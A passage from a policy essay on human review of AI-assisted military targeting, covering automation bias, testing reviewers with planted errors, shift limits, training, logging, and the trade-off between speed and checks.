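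In *Who Goes First?* (2022), Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues had 19 veterinary radiologists examine X-rays with AI advice. Those who had to record a provisional answer before seeing the advice agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong. They were also less likely to ask a colleague for a second opinion when they disagreed with it. Committing to an answer first may therefore reduce automation bias somewhat but also make reviewers more stubborn.

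Answering before seeing the AI's answer also doesn't protect people who have little confidence in their own. In Holbrook's drone experiments, everyone answered before the robot did, and most still changed their minds when it disagreed. The method works only if the reviewer has real evidence to judge. Someone who receives only a name and a score, as the Israeli officer described with Lavender, has nothing to base a first answer on.

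### Testing reviewers with planted errors

None of these measures shows how many mistakes the reviewers miss. A commander can find out by mixing in targets known to be wrong and counting how many the reviewers reject. Airport security has long done this with software that adds pictures of weapons to X-ray images of real bags.

Suppose a staff that reviews 1,000 targets a day also receives ten planted ones. After ten days it has seen 100 planted errors and caught 80, so the estimated catch rate is 80 per cent. The 95 per cent margin of error is roughly

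1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n) = 1.96 × √(0.8 × 0.2/100) = 0.078,

where p is the share caught and n the number of planted errors. The true rate is therefore probably between 72 and 88 per cent.

| Planted errors | Caught | Likely range of the true catch rate | Days needed at ten a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 40 | 69–91% | 5 |
| 100 | 80 | 72–88% | 10 |
| 400 | 320 | 76–84% | 40 |

To halve the margin, the staff needs four times as many planted errors. The formula assumes that the errors are about equally hard to find and that catching one doesn't affect the chance of catching another.

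The result also gives an estimate of how many real mistakes got through. If the same staff correctly rejected 40 real targets in those ten days, and these were 80 per cent of all mistakes, there were about 50 mistakes (40/0.8) and about ten got through. With catch rates of 88 and 72 per cent, the estimates would be about 5 and 16.

One hundred planted errors are too few to judge individual reviewers. If 20 reviewers share them equally, each sees five, and a reviewer who catches only 55 per cent of errors still has a 5 per cent chance of catching all five. One hundred errors are also barely enough to show whether reviewers get worse over a shift. If the staff catches 40 of 50 in the first half and 32 of 50 in the second, the drop is 16 percentage points, but the margin of error is about 17. With 100 errors in each half and the same catch rates, the margin falls to 12 points, and the drop would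 be fairly good evidence of a real decline.

Planted errors take little time to review, because they add only about 1 per cent to the number of targets. Making them realistic is harder. Reviewers would easily spot a target in the middle of a lake, so a high score on such cases would not show whether they would notice that a target is a school that once belonged to a military base. The test set should copy mistakes that the force has made. The results may also overstate how well reviewers perform without the test. In a laboratory search task that Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues reported in 2005, people missed 30 per cent of the objects they were looking for when one image in 100 contained one, but only 7 per cent when half the images did. If planted errors double the number of mistakes in the queue, reviewers may be more alert than they would be otherwise.

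A planted target must also never lead to a real attack. The staff could keep the planted cases in a part of the system that can't send orders, and have a second person confirm that each one has been removed afterward.

The AI Guardrails Act, one of the six Senate bills, would allow a waiver of its limits on autonomous weapons only if the system's error rate were no higher than that of trained people doing similar work. Applying this test requires first measuring how often those people are wrong. The Senate's draft defence bill contains a similar ban without the waiver.

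### Shift limits

Shorter shifts should help if people miss more as they tire, but two hospital studies show that the result depends on staffing. Christopher Landrigan and colleagues found in 2004 that junior doctors in intensive care made 36 per cent more serious errors on a traditional schedule, with shifts of 24 hours or more, than on one without such shifts. In 2020 Landrigan and another team tested a similar change in six children's intensive care units, and serious errors went up. Doctors on the new schedule had an average of 8.8 patients each instead of 6.7, and the researchers no longer found an increase after adjusting for this.

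A military staff could make the same mistake by shortening shifts without adding people. Keeping 20 reviewers on duty around the clock takes 40 people on twelve-hour shifts or 60 on eight-hour shifts. If 40 people work eight-hour shifts, only about 13 are on duty at any time, and the staff loses a third of its reviewing hours. Rotating reviewers between tasks within a shift would take fewer people. It also fits the evidence that detection often falls within half an hour in simple watching tasks, but no published test has measured how long people can review targets before their performance drops.

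### Training

The rules mention training more often than any other measure but describe it in the least detail. Just Security finds that the Senate bills don't specify how training should deal with automation bias. The West Point results suggest that trained people may follow wrong advice less often, but the results can't show which part of the cadets' education helped.

Practising with a machine that makes mistakes may prepare reviewers better than a lecture about those mistakes. In *Misuse of Automated Decision Aids* (2008), Elin Bahner, Anke-Dorothea Hüper and Dietrich Manzey had 24 people manage a simulated industrial process with software that diagnosed faults. Those who had seen the software fail during training checked its later diagnoses more thoroughly, though not completely. The Patriot crews in 2003 had trained mainly to recognise threats and had little practice with false alarms.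 Planting errors in reviewers' normal work can give them this kind of practice if they learn afterwards which ones they missed.

### Logs

A useful log would record which images and documents a reviewer opened, how long each review took, which version of the software made the recommendation, and who dismissed an alert. A commander could check it each evening and see, for example, that the typical review lasted 20 seconds, although the log itself can't stop a strike. In Uruzgan, the duty officer's written log stayed blank for two hours, during which an automatic log would have continued recording.

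The Pentagon already has a comparable rule for its programmers. Guidance that took effect in September 2026 treats AI-written code as unverified, requires a person to approve AI changes to safety-critical functions, and requires records of the models and versions used, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. Several of the Senate bills include similar record-keeping provisions for military AI, but Just Security says most of them focus on technical failures and few cover overreliance or harm to civilians.

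Storing the logs costs little compared with the staff time needed to study them, and reviewers who know that someone is timing them may leave a file open without reading it. Logs are also of little use unless someone finds out what each strike hit, because an auditor would otherwise know how long an officer had looked at a target but not whether the officer was right. The Intercept reports that the Pentagon stopped funding its database for tracking civilian harm, and that on the day the inspector general's report came out, the commander of the war in Iran said the military had no means to corroborate reports of strikes on schools and hospitals.

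### Would the slower side lose?

Many officers would object that an enemy who skips these checks will strike first. Some weapons do leave too little time for review. In The Cipher Brief's *AI, Autonomous Weapons, and the Pentagon’s $55 Billion Bet on Future War*, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of research, describes a planned space-based interceptor that would hit a hypersonic missile within 90 seconds of launch, before it releases decoys. If detection takes 30 seconds and the interceptor needs 50 to reach the missile, ten seconds are left for review. Michael says Directive 3000.09 "absolutely needs updating", partly because different autonomous systems carry different risks.

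With so little time, people have to decide beforehand where the system may fire, at what, and under what conditions they will switch it off. Directive 3000.09 does not require senior-level approval for some supervised systems that protect bases and ships against sudden or massed attacks. Summers (2026), in *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain*, notes that automatic air defences work within narrow limits that people set in advance. These limits have to suit local conditions. The Patriot batteries in Iraq faced few missiles and thousands of friendly flights, so settings suited to a heavy missile attack were dangerous there.

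Most planned strikes are different because the target will still be there after a check. A check is worth the delay if

erH > q(1 − e)V,

where e is the chance that the target is wrong, r the share of wrong targets that the check finds, H the harm from hitting a wrong one, q the chance that a real target escapes during the check, and V the value of hitting it. Suppose 2 per cent of targets are wrong and the check finds 80 per cent of them. For a launcher with a 50 per cent chance of driving away, the check pays off only if a wrong strike does more than 31 times as much harm as a correct one does good. For a building with a 1 per cent chance of losing its value in that time, the harm has to be only 0.6 times as great.

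A commander can't legally decide by this calculation alone, because the law requires feasible precautions even when acting quickly appears to be the better choice. But the calculation does show why a single rule for all targets would be bad. A half-hour check has almost no drawback when the target is a fixed building, but it may make a mobile launcher impossible to hit.

Planners of a surprise attack would reply that the first strikes warn people at the remaining targets. If they strike half the list on the first day and the other half on the second, people and missiles will have left many of the remaining buildings, so the chance of losing a target is much higher than 1 per cent. This is a good reason to finish the checks before the first strike, but a weaker reason to skip them. The United States chose when to begin its strikes in Iran, but a government that expects an attack within hours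 doesn't have this choice.

#### If review can't keep up

Other critics doubt that human review would work in a large war. David Deptula, a retired US Air Force general, argues in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?* that a system made for fighting insurgents is unlikely to be useful in a war with an opponent like China, where the pace and scale would be far greater. Staffing alone is not a reason for this doubt. At the US Army's planning figure of 1,500 targets a day, 45 reviewers who are busy 70 per cent of the time could spend 15 minutes on each. But many of those targets would be vehicles that move within minutes, communications might fail, and experienced reviewers would be hard to replace.

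Summers accepts that Western forces can't keep their present form of oversight at machine speed, and concludes that they should redesign it. He wants allied governments to agree now which judgements must remain human, and to use AI to improve oversight as well as to speed up targeting. Under British doctrine, a legal adviser already considers whether a strike would be lawful, and a policy adviser separately considers whether it would be wise. Software could do more of the searching and comparing, leaving people more time for questions such as whether a lawful strike would split a coalition.

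People can also set rules for whole classes of targets and then audit a sample. Auditing takes little time, but it protects few of the people at risk. If 1 per cent of 1,500 targets are wrong and reviewers check a random 10 per cent before the strikes, they will on average find one or two of the 15 wrong ones. Over several days they can detect a rise in the error rate, but each school on the list has a 90 per cent chance of not being checked. Auditing therefore makes more sense for tanks in open country than for buildings in a town.

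William Bender, a retired general and former Air Force chief information officer, supports congressional oversight but worries that restrictions will remain after the technology has improved. Testing with planted errors could address this concern. A force could relax a check once tests show that it no longer catches anything, and tighten it again when the enemy or the terrain changes.

Review may also help a side win, so the slower side does not necessarily lose. The two missiles that hit the Minab school did not damage Iran's navy. Representative Jason Crow, who served in Iraq and Afghanistan, told the House hearing in May that the United States had ultimately lost the support of people in both countries. The inspector general found that officials in the Joint Staff and the commands linked the civilian-harm programme to the success of their missions. Fadel and Bowman relay ProPublica's reporting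 that Hegseth asked top commanders about three options for cutting or closing the programme, and that all the commanders opposed the cuts.
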